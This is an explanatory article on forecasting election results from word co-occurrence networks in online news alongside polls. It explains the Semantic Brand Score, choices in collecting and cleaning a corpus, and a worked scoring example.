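# Forecasting elections from word networks in online news, alongside polls

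## What a forecast from news text is, and where the idea came from

Forecasting an election from news text means estimating each candidate's share of the vote from how journalists write about the candidates, without polling voters. The method is most useful late in a campaign. Italian law, for example, forbids publishing polls in the fifteen days before a vote (a poll blackout), so the last published polls become outdated while news sites publish thousands of articles that name the candidates. A program can collect those articles, build a network linking words that appear near one another, and compute a number from each candidate's place in the network. An analyst then treats these numbers as estimated vote shares.

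Andrea Fronzetti Colladon, an engineering scholar at the University of Perugia, made the best-known attempt. His paper *Forecasting Election Results by Studying Brand Importance in Online News* (2020) used about 35,000 articles on four Italian votes held in 2016 and 2018. He argued for the method largely on practical grounds. Polls cost money and take time, and fewer people answer them than used to, whereas a program can repeat the text analysis at almost no cost. He thought the method could add to polls rather than replace them, especially in the weeks when publishing polls is banned.

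A corpus is the set of texts collected for one analysis, and a text signal is any estimate of electoral standing computed from texts rather than survey answers. What a text signal might add to polls depends on what polls do and where they go wrong.

### What a poll measures

A vote-intention poll asks a sample of people how they would vote, and the pollster uses their answers to estimate how the whole electorate would vote. Some of the error in this estimate is sampling error, which comes from chance. Even if the pollster picks 1,000 people at random from an evenly divided electorate, the sample will rarely split exactly 500 to 500. Statisticians can calculate the likely size of this error. The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is a candidate's share and n is the number of respondents. For a share of 50% and 1,000 respondents, the margin is about 3.1 percentage points,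 so roughly 95 in 100 such samples would give a share within that distance of the true one. Quadrupling the sample size halves the margin.

Bias is error in the same direction every time, and a bigger sample does not reduce it. Suppose a race is tied, but 6% of candidate A's supporters agree to answer a pollster and only 5% of candidate B's do. The sample will contain six A voters for every five B voters, which puts A at 54.5% and nine points ahead, whether the pollster calls ten thousand people or ten million. Averaging many polls does not help either if they all reach the same kind of willing respondent.

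Some groups answer surveys more readily than others. Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) gives the example of college graduates. Pollsters correct for this by weighting, which means counting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily. Pew's own polls typically adjust on twelve characteristics. But weighting corrects only the imbalances that pollsters have thought to measure. Election pollsters, unlike other opinion pollsters, also have to guess which respondents will vote. About a third of eligible Americans don't vote in presidential elections, and many people feel social pressure to say they will.

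The published margin of error covers none of this. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 American state-level elections. The average error was about twice what most reported margins implied, according to Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, 'Margin of Error' Gets New Scrutiny* (2020). The polls all dated from the last three weeks of their campaigns, according to *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, so late changes of mind probably explain only part of the gap. The data journalist G. Elliott Morris found much the same in a larger set of 10,443 polls from 1998 to 2025, described in *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*. Under sampling theory, about 5% of polls should miss the lead of one candidate over the other by more than their margin, but about 23% did.

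Text signals have no nonresponse problem, an advantage their advocates emphasize. Fronzetti Colladon and Grippa (2020) point out in *Brand Intelligence Analytics* that text analysis avoids small samples and interviewees who know they are being observed. They add that a set of texts could represent "the expressions of an entire population", such as all the news articles about Greta Thunberg. This is true, but the population is one of articles, not voters. Collecting every article about an election removes sampling error with respect to the news, but does not show how closely the news resembles the electorate. Any mismatch between the two biases the forecast, and collecting more articles will not reduce that bias.

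### Present standing and the vote to come

A vote-intention poll estimates current support for candidates or parties. People often read it as a forecast, and close to election day the difference may be small, but using it as one requires assuming that opinion will stay the same or change in a way the forecaster can specify. Opinion does sometimes shift during a campaign. Surveys in the summer of 2024 recorded notable changes in American voters' attitudes after Joe Biden left the presidential race, and Pew Research Center warns that a poll taken straight after such an event may pick up a change that soon fades.

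Other methods are designed to predict the outcome directly. In a vote-expectation survey, interviewers ask respondents who they think will win, regardless of whom they prefer. In a prediction market, traders bet money on the result, and analysts derive a forecast from those bets.

A forecast from news text assumes first that a candidate's place in the coverage corresponds to present support, and second that this support will last until the day of the vote. The simple version of the method takes each candidate's share of the total score as a forecast vote share. It does not adjust for changes before the vote, so it is strictly an estimate of current standing that the analyst uses as a forecast. How much this matters depends on the lead time, the interval between the last data used and the vote. The first assumption is contentious, but the second is fairly safe in most campaigns when the lead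 time is a week.

### How to measure a miss

After the vote, the analyst can compare the forecast with the result. The simplest summary is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap between forecast and result across candidates, in percentage points, ignoring whether each forecast was too high or too low. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each gap by the candidate's actual result before averaging, so the same gap counts for more when the candidate's vote share is smaller.

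Fronzetti Colladon illustrates the difference with one party that is forecast to win 6% of the vote but wins 1%, and another that is forecast to win 45% but wins 40%.

| | Result | Forecast | Gap in points | Gap as a percentage of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small party | 1% | 6% | 5 | 500% |
| Large party | 40% | 45% | 5 | 12.5% |
| Average | | | 5 (MAE) | 256.25% (MAPE) |

The two forecasts are equally bad by the first measure, but by the second, the forecast for the small party is forty times worse. This fits the intuition that mistaking a fringe party for a modest one is a worse error than slightly overestimating a leading one. Fronzetti Colladon prefers the MAPE for this reason, though it has oddities, some of which he acknowledges. A forecast that is too low can contribute at most 100%, because the lowest possible forecast is zero, while one that is too high has no such limit.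 The table also shows that a single tiny party can dominate the average.

The choice of measure can change which forecast looks more accurate. A method that estimates small parties well but misjudges a large one looks good on the MAPE and mediocre on the MAE. In one of the four Italian votes, the text forecast came closer than the last polls on one measure but not on the other.

### Networks, and what it means to be central in one

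A network is a set of things, called nodes, and the connections among them, called links. In an office, each employee could be a node, with a link between any two who eat lunch together and a weight on that link equal to the number of lunches they have shared.

A person can be central in such a network in more than one way. Ana eats with nine people in the accounts department, who also eat with each other. Bruno eats with only two people, one in accounts and one in the warehouse, but nobody else links the two departments. Gossip from the warehouse can therefore reach accounts only through him, and if he left, the network would split in two. Network analysts call the number of links a node has its degree, which is much higher for Ana. Bruno's position gives him high betweenness, which measures how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes.

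In a co-occurrence network, the nodes are words, and a link joins two words that appear within a set distance of each other in the texts. The link's weight is the number of times they do. In Fronzetti Colladon's example, the phrase "Happy Holidays!" occurs ten times in a corpus, so the link between its two words has a weight of 10. A candidate's name is also a node. In coverage of a race for mayor, a name that appears only beside "debate" and "poll" has few links. If the name also appears in articles about buses, the football stadium and the city's debts, it has more links and may connect words that never appear near each other.

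A link in the network shows only that two words appear near each other. If one article calls a candidate a thief and another praises the same candidate for catching a thief, both produce the same link between the candidate's name and "thief".

### From Web pages to brands

The use of betweenness to track politicians is older than the Italian work. Peter Gloor and his collaborators had already developed Condor, a program that maps who and what is prominent on the Web. In one version of the procedure, described in *Coolhunting for the World's Thought Leaders* (2013), Condor gathers the most important blogs that mention a person, uses a search engine to find other blogs that link to them, and ranks the sites by betweenness. Another map links two people whenever they appear on the same Web page. The paper dates this approach to 2005 and lists brands, companies, concepts and individuals among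 the things people had compared with it.

Gloor et al. (2009), in *Web Science 2.0*, repeatedly calculated the betweenness of the names of brands, films and politicians to identify and predict trends in their popularity. One example, the 2008 American presidential election, compared their betweenness measure with general Web buzz only qualitatively, so it gives no error in percentage points to compare with a poll's. But the paper already contained the main idea that one can estimate a politician's popularity from a position in a network of online text, using the same tool as for a film.

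Fronzetti Colladon, who had worked with Gloor, applied the idea to marketing research. *The Semantic Brand Score* (Fronzetti Colladon, 2018) introduced the SBS, which measures how important a brand is in a body of text. He suggested commercial uses, such as forecasting a company's share price or comparing a brand with its competitors. The score is the sum of three parts put on a common scale. Prevalence is how often a name is mentioned, diversity is how many different words it occurs with, and connectivity, the part closest to Gloor's work, is the name's betweenness.

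The first two parts, prevalence and diversity, draw on the marketing scholar Kevin Lane Keller's theory of brand knowledge. Keller argued in 1993 that a brand is valuable to the extent that knowing it changes how people respond to its marketing. He described that knowledge as a network in memory, consisting of awareness (whether people recall and recognise the name) and image (what they associate with it). Prevalence stands in for awareness, on the reasoning that readers are more likely to recall a name they have met often. Diversity partly stands in for image. Connectivity has no counterpart in Keller's model, and Fronzetti Colladon presents it as a new construct. He claims only that the SBS captures Keller's idea "at least partially".

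The SBS leaves out two parts of Keller's account of brand value. Keller's valuable brand has associations that are favourable as well as strong and unique, but the SBS does not measure favourability. Keller's associations are also held in consumers' memory, while the SBS is computed from what authors write, and frequent mention of a name is first of all evidence that the authors know it. In customer reviews the authors are the consumers, but journalists write the news, so an analyst using news articles has to assume that voters have in mind what journalists write about, or at least that the coverage lines up with how they vote.

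### The candidate as a brand

The calculation also works for words that aren't products. Fronzetti Colladon and Grippa say that a "brand" may be a politician's name or a set of words for a concept such as innovation. *Forecasting consumer confidence through semantic network analysis of online news* (2021) scores economic keywords, and *Do media narratives shape foreign ownership?* (2024) applies the score to news about African regions. In the Italian election study, the brands were the names of candidates and party leaders and, for a referendum, the words "Yes" and "No".

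Political marketing scholars had already compared voters' choices with shoppers' choices and found links between a candidate's brand image and electoral success. They generally measured brand image with questionnaires, which are slow and expensive. The SBS was meant to measure it without them.

A candidate's importance in the news can be only loosely related to popularity, as an example from Fronzetti Colladon and Grippa shows. They scored the four leading candidates for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination on 50,000 articles from November 2019, and Biden was consistently ahead. He also led many polls at the time, but the two researchers attribute his scores largely to the controversy over his son's activities in Ukraine and the impeachment proceedings against Donald Trump that followed. Those events put Biden's name into many articles that had little to do with whether Democrats wanted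 to nominate him.

Fronzetti Colladon gives two reasons to expect the score to correlate with votes. The first is that coverage makes names familiar. Reading a politician's name activates what a citizen already remembers about that person, so heavy coverage may lead readers to think more about some candidates than others. The second is that popularity leads to coverage, because journalists pay more attention to candidates who do well in the polls. *Wikipedia traffic data and electoral prediction* (2015) takes the second view when it calls a correlation between parties' news mentions and their vote shares "not too surprising".

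Fronzetti Colladon does not choose between the two explanations and tests only the general hypothesis that importance in the news can predict the result. Either explanation would support a forecast, but they differ on how much the text signal adds to a poll. If coverage merely follows the polls, the signal mostly repeats poll information, and during a polling blackout it can be no more current than the last published figures plus whatever reporters learn for themselves. If coverage wins votes, the signal could show a change before any poll does. The explanations also differ when a candidate is in the news for reasons unconnected with support, as Biden was in November 2019. The extra attention might still bring votes if coverage wins them, but if coverage only follows the polls, that attention just adds error to the forecast.

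## Choosing and collecting the texts

Fronzetti Colladon collected his Italian articles with a Python program that sent keyword searches to Event Registry, a commercial database of online news. Collecting articles this way is quick but involves many small decisions. The analyst has to check each one, because any of them can raise one candidate's score at another's expense.

### News, blogs or social media

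Edited news reports what journalists and the people they quote say, while blogs and commentary express the views of people who want to persuade. Social media posts represent ordinary voters more closely, but only those who post, and much of the text can come from a few very active accounts.

Fronzetti Colladon searched only news, excluding blogs and press releases. He cites a 2017 Reuters Institute study which found that people aged 18 to 44 got their news mostly online and older people mostly from television, while social media was a much less important source. Because broadcasts are hard to collect as text, he assumes that much of what they report also appears online, and so uses online articles as a proxy for the television news that older voters watch.

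Excluding press releases makes sense because parties write them too and could raise their scores by issuing more. Blogs pose a similar risk if one side's supporters blog more than the other's. An analyst who wants to include blogs can compute scores separately for each type of source. If a candidate scores far higher in blogs than in newspapers, the forecast depends on how many blogs the corpus contains.

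Restricted access to social media data now limits which texts researchers can collect. The software that Fronzetti Colladon and Grippa described in 2020 could fetch tweets through Twitter's API, an interface that lets other programs request data. *Media Cloud 2.0* (Bermejo, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers can no longer pull rich data from Facebook or X (formerly Twitter) in this way. Many earlier text forecasts relied on tweets, so their methods are now hard to repeat.

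### Event Registry, GDELT and the free archives

When Fronzetti Colladon used it, Event Registry collected more than 100,000 articles a day from about 75,000 feeds, and about 2.74% of the articles were in Italian. Event Registry's *Use the power of AI to turn news content into actionable insights* now advertises over 150,000 sources in more than 60 languages. The database supplies full text, and customers pay in tokens. Event Registry's *Pricing for API data access* lists a price of five tokens per year searched for each batch of up to 100 archived articles. At that rate, collecting the four Italian corpora again would take about 1,750 tokens. The cheapest paid plan provides 5,000 tokens a month for $90. The free plan covers only the last thirty days, so anyone relying on it has to collect articles during the campaign.

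GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone, is free and covers more than 100 languages, but it does not provide the articles themselves. One of its datasets, which starts in 2020, lists words from each article with up to seven words of context on either side and each word's approximate position in the article. *Free Access to World News* (Fronzetti Colladon and Vestrelli, 2025) presents a program that rebuilds articles from these fragments. The program joins two fragments when the opening words of one match the closing words of the other, and repeats this until no more fragments fit.

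They checked the result against Event Registry's copies, including 79 articles from the Italian newspaper *La Repubblica*. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity for *La Repubblica* was 0.83, rising to 0.94 among pairs that shared at least 80% of their words. The first figure is probably too low, partly because the two databases sometimes hold different versions of an article. The second is probably too high, because the restriction also excludes articles that the program recovered only in part. The program's real accuracy probably lies in between, which should be good enough for counting words. However, the known faults affect the opening of the article, which is the part that the Italian study used. GDELT's data sometimes lack the headline, and sometimes attach the end of an article to its beginning. The program tries to detect and remove this second fault.

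GDELT also excludes articles that are too long or too short, and those whose language its software cannot identify with enough confidence, according to its *Announcing The New Web News NGrams 3.0 Dataset*. An analyst should therefore check whether brief agency reports are missing.

Searching GDELT has also become harder. In 2026 GDELT said that demand had outgrown its search system, which was dropping requests at busy times, and announced a replacement. Until the move is complete, GDELT's *Using The New Web NGrams Dataset To Find Relevant Coverage* directs researchers to files of four-word phrases to download and search themselves. The files give each article's title and web address, so researchers can use them to find coverage, but the phrases are too short for a network like the Italian one, which linked words up to seven apart.

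The two databases do not draw on the same news. Kwak and An (2016), in *Two Tales of the World*, compared them on ten days in 2015. GDELT held 169,324 articles in Italian and Event Registry 37,214. In all languages together, GDELT covered 63,268 websites and Event Registry 20,754, but only 13,867 appeared in both. Even among the busiest tenth of GDELT's sites, Event Registry lacked about 40%. The two still ranked countries by amount of coverage in much the same way, with a correlation of 0.87, so different outlets need not produce a different overall picture. Nobody can assume that this holds for candidates, but it is easy to check by running the same search on both databases and comparing the score shares. (Anyone repeating the Italian study should use Event Registry. GDELT's *IJF*, a blog post, presents the study as a use of GDELT's data, but the paper itself describes collecting from Event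 Registry.)

Two free archives offer alternatives. Media Cloud, run by a consortium of American universities and a non-profit, holds over 1.8 billion stories, 4.5% of them in Italian. For copyright reasons, users can search the text but not download it, so they have to fetch the articles themselves from a list of addresses. *Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026) describes a collection of 1.35 billion articles, cleaned and indexed from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with the country of origin identified for 83.4% of them. The collection starts in August 2016, too late for the Rome election but early enough for the referendum. The charts in the University of Graz's *A queryable corpus of (almost) all the news in the world*, a post about the same project, use the date on which the crawler saved each page. This can differ from the publication date, so sorting articles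 by it could put some of them in the wrong week.

### Publishers that shut out crawlers

All these collections depend on crawlers, programs that visit websites and copy their pages. Many publishers now block crawlers that gather text for AI companies, as *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (2025) documents. They do this mainly with robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a site crawlers may visit.

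The gaps this leaves are systematic. Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* reports that 34% of the 50 biggest publishers, including the BBC, *The New York Times* and *The Telegraph*, blocked every AI crawler in the analysis. Another 14%, including Fox News, GB News and *The Independent*, blocked none. Daily Maverick reported in May 2026 that 30.4% of 263 South African news sites blocked at least one AI crawler, and that these were overwhelmingly large publishers. In *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), a survey by the web-scraping company Zyte, 51 of the 100 newspaper sites blocked Common Crawl's crawler.

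The effect on databases that do not train AI models is less clear. Media Cloud's yearly volume has fallen since 2022. Bermejo and colleagues suspect stricter controls or a decline in the feeds through which sites announce new articles, but have not established which. Missing articles are also getting harder to recover. *The Guardian*, *The New York Times* and other large publishers have confirmed they are ending the Internet Archive's access to their pages, according to *News sites are locking out the Internet Archive to stop AI crawling*.

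The worst case for a forecaster is that a large newspaper disappears from the database halfway through a campaign. If that paper wrote a lot about one candidate, the candidate's score falls even though the coverage has not changed. A table of articles per outlet per week will show the gap. An outlet that drops from forty election stories one week to none the next has almost certainly blocked the crawler or changed its website.

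### What to search for

Fronzetti Colladon searched for terms about the event as well as the candidates' names. For the referendum he used only terms about the event, the Italian for "referendum", "constitutional" and "constitution", and accepted any article that contained at least one. He found that practically every article about the vote contained one, so he did not need to add the name of Matteo Renzi, the prime minister who campaigned for a Yes. For Rome he used terms such as "municipal election" together with "Rome". The general election had no equally distinctive word, so he combined "election" and "elections" with the names of parties and leaders, including acronyms and nicknames.

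The reason is that the SBS measures a name's importance within a whole discussion. If every article in the corpus names a candidate, the corpus lacks reports that name none, such as those on turnout, the voting system or the content of a reform, and the analyst measures only how central candidates are to articles about candidates. A list of names can also cause uneven errors. If it includes one leader's nickname but not another's, the search misses some of the second leader's coverage. To find such gaps, the analyst can read everything a newspaper published on one day and note which election stories the search failed to return.

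Searching by name also causes the opposite error, bringing in articles unrelated to the vote. Silvio Berlusconi, who led one of the parties in 2018, also controlled television channels and newspapers, so a search for his name can return business stories. Reading a hundred random articles for each candidate shows how serious the problem is. A similar number of irrelevant articles for everyone does limited harm, but if 30% of one candidate's articles are off topic and only 5% of another's, the first candidate's score is too high.

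Fronzetti Colladon left out words for parties' ideological leanings, such as "socialists". These words were much rarer than the other terms and sometimes led to articles on other subjects. They were also mostly redundant, because an article that contained one usually also named a party or leader. Researchers can judge any doubtful term on the same grounds by running the search with and without it and reading only the articles it adds.

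### Which days to include

| Vote | Articles from | Number of articles | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional referendum | 3 October to 3 December 2016 | 17,678 | 285 |
| Rome, first round | 4 April to 4 June 2016 | 4,370 | 70 |
| Rome, second round | 6 to 18 June 2016 | 1,422 | 109 |
| General election | 3 January to 3 March 2018 | 11,214 | 187 |

Each corpus ends the day before the vote because many articles from voting day contained exit polls, partial counts or other news of the outcome. Including them is tempting because it makes the method look better, but the forecast would then partly rely on the result it is meant to predict. Excluding the day by publication date may not be enough, since newspapers update their pages, and an article first published on Saturday can include Sunday's result by the time a crawler copies it. Searching the final corpus for phrases such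 as "exit poll" and for the winning percentage should catch most cases. The second-round corpus for Rome begins the day after the first round, so it includes reports of that round's result. This is legitimate, as everyone knew the result before the second vote, but it gave the text forecast information that the last polls, taken before the first round, did not have.

Fronzetti Colladon computed his main scores weekly, after finding daily scores less accurate and less stable. With about 70 articles a day for the first round in Rome, a single interview or scandal could easily dominate a day's coverage. Weekly scores are also easier to compare with polls, which don't appear every day. But they reflect change more slowly, because an event on a Friday affects only the last three days of a week that ends on Sunday. An analyst can check whether a window is long enough by moving its start by a day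 or two. If the score shares jump, there are too few articles to support the forecast. Averaging seven daily scores gives a different result from a weekly score, because the program builds a single network from the whole week's text.

### How much of each article to read

The Italian study used only the first 30% of each article, including the headline. Fronzetti Colladon justifies this with research by the web-usability specialist Jakob Nielsen, who found that users have time to read at most 28% of the words on an average page. Event Registry did not mark which part of the body was the summary or lead paragraph, so a fixed percentage was a practical approximation. Analyzing less text also saves a good deal of computing time.

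Nielsen's figure is weak support for using only the first 30% of each article. It is an upper limit on how many words people read on web pages in general, and it doesn't show that they read the first ones. A preliminary analysis gives better support, because forecasts from the full articles were no better than those from the first 30%. This makes the rule reasonable for these four votes, but it doesn't show that readers' habits explain the result.

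Keeping only the first 30% of each article leaves 60 words of a 200-word agency report and 600 words of a 2,000-word profile. If reporters tend to list minor candidates in the closing paragraphs, the cut removes them and inflates the front-runners' score shares. If a paywall limits the database to the first 100 words of an article, the cut leaves just 30. Many texts of nearly identical length from one outlet are a sign that the database holds truncated articles. Analysts can compute the score shares at 30%, 50% and 100% to see whether the cut matters. If it does, they need a reason for choosing one percentage that does not depend on the election result.

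### Popular outlets and copied articles

In the Italian study, an article on an obscure site counted as much as one in a national newspaper. Fronzetti Colladon lists this as a limitation and suggests weighting articles by the number of visitors to each site. The software described by Fronzetti Colladon and Grippa can weight sources, so if source A has ten times the weight of source B, a mention in A counts as ten mentions in B, and the program adjusts the links between words accordingly.

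Without weights, the outlets that publish most have the most influence, and they are not necessarily the ones people read. Kwak and An found that the busiest tenth of sources supplied almost 80% of the articles in both GDELT and Event Registry. Among the 100 largest sources, the number of articles had almost no correlation with web traffic in GDELT and only a weak, statistically insignificant one in Event Registry. Agenzia Nova, an Italian news agency, supplied 13,261 articles in one of the databases, while the median source in either supplied six or fewer.

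Good weights are hard to find. Fronzetti Colladon and Grippa proposed the Alexa ranking of websites, which Amazon has since closed. In 2025 Event Registry still listed how many times people had shared an article on social media, but these counts reflect the habits of people who share articles. Poor weights can be worse than none, because they can let one newspaper and its owner's preferences decide the forecast. To detect this, the analyst can leave out each major outlet in turn and recompute the scores. If the forecast moves several points when one newspaper is left out, it mostly reflects that newspaper's coverage.

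When fifty sites print the same agency report, a program that keeps every copy counts each name and each chance pairing of words in it fifty times, so accidental links look like firm associations. The copies do carry some information, because fifty sites reach more readers than one, but their number in the corpus depends on the sites' contracts with the agency and on which sites the database covers, as well as on public interest. Where readership figures exist, it would be best to keep one copy and weight it by the combined readership of the sites. Otherwise, removing the duplicates is safer, and the analyst can report the scores with and without them. The Italian paper does not describe removing duplicates.

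Removing repeated web addresses leaves copies of the same report in the collection, because each site gives the report its own address. In their validation, Fronzetti Colladon and Vestrelli also removed articles whose text was identical after cleaning, but this misses copies to which an editor has added a sentence. The usual solution is to compare the words of each pair of articles and treat pairs with a very high overlap as copies. A sentence of ten or more words that appears on dozens of sites is an easily spotted sign of copying.

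### Names that vary and names that are ordinary words

Journalists write "Matteo Renzi" in one sentence and "Renzi" in the next. Unless the program treats these as the same name, it splits his mentions and associations between different words, and his score comes out too low. Fronzetti Colladon replaced all versions of a name with a single term before building the network. For the Five Star Movement in 2018, he also combined two people, its leader Luigi Di Maio and founder Beppe Grillo, because news about the party often mentioned both. That is harder to defend as a general rule, since other parties also have more than one famous politician. If an analyst combines names for one party, the fair test is to do it for all of them and see how much the forecast changes.

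Merging too much is also a risk. A bare surname may belong to a footballer or a relative, and several names in the Italian data are also ordinary words (*raggi* means "rays", *meloni* "melons" and *grasso* "fat"). Capital letters usually distinguish the names from the words, but standard text preparation converts everything to lowercase, so names have to be replaced before that step. Entity-linking software, which works out whom a name refers to, can help with shared surnames.

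The referendum was the hardest case because its two "candidates" were the words "Yes" and "No". In Italian, *no* is also an everyday word, and *sì* ("yes") differs only by its accent from *si*, a very common pronoun. A program that strips accents will count every *si* as support for Yes, while one that deletes very common words may remove both answers. Fronzetti Colladon does not explain how he separated the ballot options from ordinary usage. If everyday uses of *no* were counted, they raised the score of the side that won with 59.1% of the vote, so the forecast would have looked correct partly because of a counting error. An analyst can estimate the problem by reading 200 random occurrences of each word and counting how many refer to the ballot. Counting *no* in the same newspapers' articles on unrelated subjects would also show roughly how often the word appears without a referendum.

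## Building the word network and scoring each candidate

Once the articles are collected and each candidate is referred to by a single name, a program can turn a week of news into a network of words. It prepares the words, links those that appear close together, deletes the weakest links, and scores each word by adding up three measurements. The calculation can be done by hand on a small corpus, as shown below for two invented candidates, Rossi and Bianchi.

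### Preparing the words

In the Italian study, Fronzetti Colladon first removed punctuation, special characters and stop-words, which are words such as "the", "of" and "with" that appear beside almost everything. The program then split the text into words, converted them to lowercase and stemmed them, cutting off their endings so that different forms count as one word. "Happy" becomes "happi", and the Italian *elezione* and *elezioni* ("election" and "elections") both become *elezion*. Without stemming, a candidate whose name appeared near both forms would be counted as having two associations instead of one.

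Stemming worsens the confusion between surnames and ordinary words. A standard Italian stemmer cuts *rossi*, *rosso* and *rossa*, all forms of the word for "red", to the same stem, so a report about a driver running a red light would count as a mention of a candidate called Rossi. The term that replaces each candidate's name should therefore be an invented string of letters that the stemmer cannot merge with a real word.

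Removing stop-words usually deletes "not", so "Rossi will cut taxes" and "Rossi will not cut taxes" are reduced to the same words. This does little harm to a measure of importance, because both sentences connect Rossi with taxes, but measuring tone requires the original sentences.

### Linking words and dropping weak links

The program next links each word to every other word within seven positions of it and counts how often each pair occurs. Because the stop-words are already gone, a link can span more than seven words of the original text. In the sentence "Rossi, who governed the region for ten years with the liberals, will cut the tax," the word "tax" comes fourteen words after "Rossi", but only seven words after it once the stop-words are removed, just close enough for a link. The punctuation is gone too, so links can cross from one sentence into the next. They should not cross from one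 article into another, and the procedure in *Do media narratives shape foreign ownership?* prevents this by preparing each article separately.

A text with 100 words left after preparation contains 672 pairs of words within the window of seven positions, and many of these pairs occur by chance. Fronzetti Colladon therefore deleted every link with a weight below 2, reasoning that a pair found only once in the corpus is probably random or unimportant. This filter doesn't remove chance pairs from copied articles, because two copies are enough to give each pair a weight of 2.

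### Three measurements and their sum

Prevalence is a plain count:

Prevalence(i) = number of times word i appears in the corpus

Diversity, in the version behind the Italian forecasts, is the word's degree:

Diversity(i) = number of different words linked to word i

Degree gives equal credit for every neighbour. In election news, though, a link to "vote" hardly distinguishes one candidate from another, since "vote" appears near everybody. Fronzetti Colladon and Naldi (2020), in *Distinctiveness centrality in social networks*, proposed a family of measures that give more credit for neighbours with few links of their own. Later versions of the SBS use one of them:

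Diversity(i) = Σ log₁₀((N − 1) / g(j)), summed over every word j linked to word i

Here N is the number of words in the network and g(j) is the degree of the neighbour j. In a network of 10,001 words, a neighbour linked to all 10,000 others adds 0 to the score, one with 1,000 links adds 1, and one with 10 links adds 3. The general formula also raises g(j) to a power the analyst chooses, and if that power is above 1, the best-connected neighbours lower the score. The SBS leaves the power at 1, so no association can lower a candidate's score.

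The reasoning comes from marketing, where a brand benefits from associations that its competitors lack. But in news text, a word with few links may be a misspelling or a place name from a single story. The later formula gives such words the most weight, so it depends more on good pruning than the simple count of links does.

In *Is 'distinctiveness centrality' actually distinctive?*, Neal (2024) objects that the measure is not new. He compared it with two older ones, beta centrality from 1987 and gamma centrality from 2011, on the networks that Fronzetti Colladon and Naldi had used and on one more. All three ranked the nodes in the same or nearly the same order. He recommends the older measures because they are better known and more flexible. His objection weakens any claim that the formula captures something other measures miss, but it does not show that the later SBS gives wrong answers.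 His comparison also covers only rankings, while a forecast of vote shares depends on how far apart the scores are, which can differ even between measures that rank the nodes identically.

Both versions of diversity are still in use. *Topic, Sentiment and Impact Analysis* (2020), which studies social media posts about Covid-19, counts links, while *Decoding excellence* (2024), which studies job descriptions, uses the later formula. An analyst therefore needs to check which version each paper used before comparing their scores.

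Connectivity is weighted betweenness centrality:

Connectivity(i) = Σ s(j, k, i) / s(j, k), summed over every pair of other words j and k

The bottom term, s(j, k), is the number of shortest paths between words j and k, and the top term is the number of those paths that pass through word i. If two words are joined by two shortest paths and only one passes through the candidate's name, that pair of words adds one half.

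To find the shortest paths, the program gives each link a length of 1 divided by its weight, so a link between two words that co-occur twenty times has a length of 1/20. The length of a path is the sum of the lengths of its links. A direct link is therefore not always the shortest route. A link with a weight of 2 has a length of 0.5, while a path over two links with weights of 10 has a length of only 0.2. As a result, shortest paths tend to run through words that the news uses constantly. The original score from 2018 ignored the weights and counted every link as one step. Fronzetti Colladon changed this for the election study because frequent pairings ought to count for more.

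The three measurements are on very different scales, so the program standardises each one before adding them:

SBS(i) = (PR(i) − mean PR) / sd PR + (DI(i) − mean DI) / sd DI + (CO(i) − mean CO) / sd CO

PR, DI and CO stand for prevalence, diversity and connectivity, and sd is the standard deviation. The means and standard deviations cover all the words in the network, not just the candidates. Fronzetti Colladon, Grippa and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Antecedents of Consumer Confidence through Semantic Network Analysis*, specify that they standardised each period separately. An average word scores zero, and a below-average word has a negative score. The score has no fixed maximum, so an SBS means little until the analyst compares it with a rival's or with the candidate's earlier scores.

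### Rossi and Bianchi

Suppose that a week of news, after preparation, consists of these fragments:

- "rossi tax plan", three times
- "rossi school", twice
- "bianchi tax", five times
- "school teacher", twice

The network has six words and six links. The word "rossi" is linked to "tax" and "plan" with a weight of 3 each, and to "school" with a weight of 2. "Tax" and "plan" are linked with a weight of 3, "bianchi" and "tax" with a weight of 5, and "school" and "teacher" with a weight of 2. Every link has a weight of at least 2, so pruning removes nothing.

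Both candidates have five mentions. Rossi has a degree of 3, and Bianchi, whose name appears only beside "tax", has a degree of 1.

Rossi's betweenness is 6. Deleting the name would split the network into two pieces, one with "tax", "plan" and "bianchi" and the other with "school" and "teacher". Every path between the two pieces passes through Rossi, which gives 3 × 2 = 6 pairs of words. No other pair's shortest path passes through Rossi, because words in the same piece have shorter routes to each other. Bianchi has only one link, so no path between other words passes through that name, and its betweenness is 0.

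| Word | Mentions | Degree | Betweenness | SBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rossi | 5 | 3 | 6 | 3.00 |
| bianchi | 5 | 1 | 0 | −1.92 |
| tax | 8 | 3 | 4 | 3.76 |
| school | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.42 |
| plan | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1.75 |
| teacher | 2 | 1 | 0 | −3.51 |
| Mean | 4.5 | 2 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 1.89 | 0.82 | 2.43 | |

The standard deviations use a divisor of six, the number of words, rather than the five used for a sample. The difference is negligible in a network of realistic size.

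Rossi's standardised prevalence is (5 − 4.5) / 1.89 = 0.26, diversity is (3 − 2) / 0.82 = 1.22, and connectivity is (6 − 2.33) / 2.43 = 1.51. Before rounding, these add up to 3.00. Bianchi has the same prevalence, 0.26, but −1.22 for diversity and −0.96 for connectivity, for a total of −1.92. The word "tax" scores higher than both candidates, but the analyst compares the candidates only with each other.

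Under the later diversity formula, Rossi's raw diversity is log₁₀(5/3) + log₁₀(5/2) + log₁₀(5/2) = 1.02, and Bianchi's is log₁₀(5/3) = 0.22. Rossi's SBS falls to 2.54 and Bianchi's to −1.97. Rossi's falls more because "tax", which has as many links as Rossi, now gets a higher diversity score for being Bianchi's only neighbour. This raises the standard Rossi is measured against.

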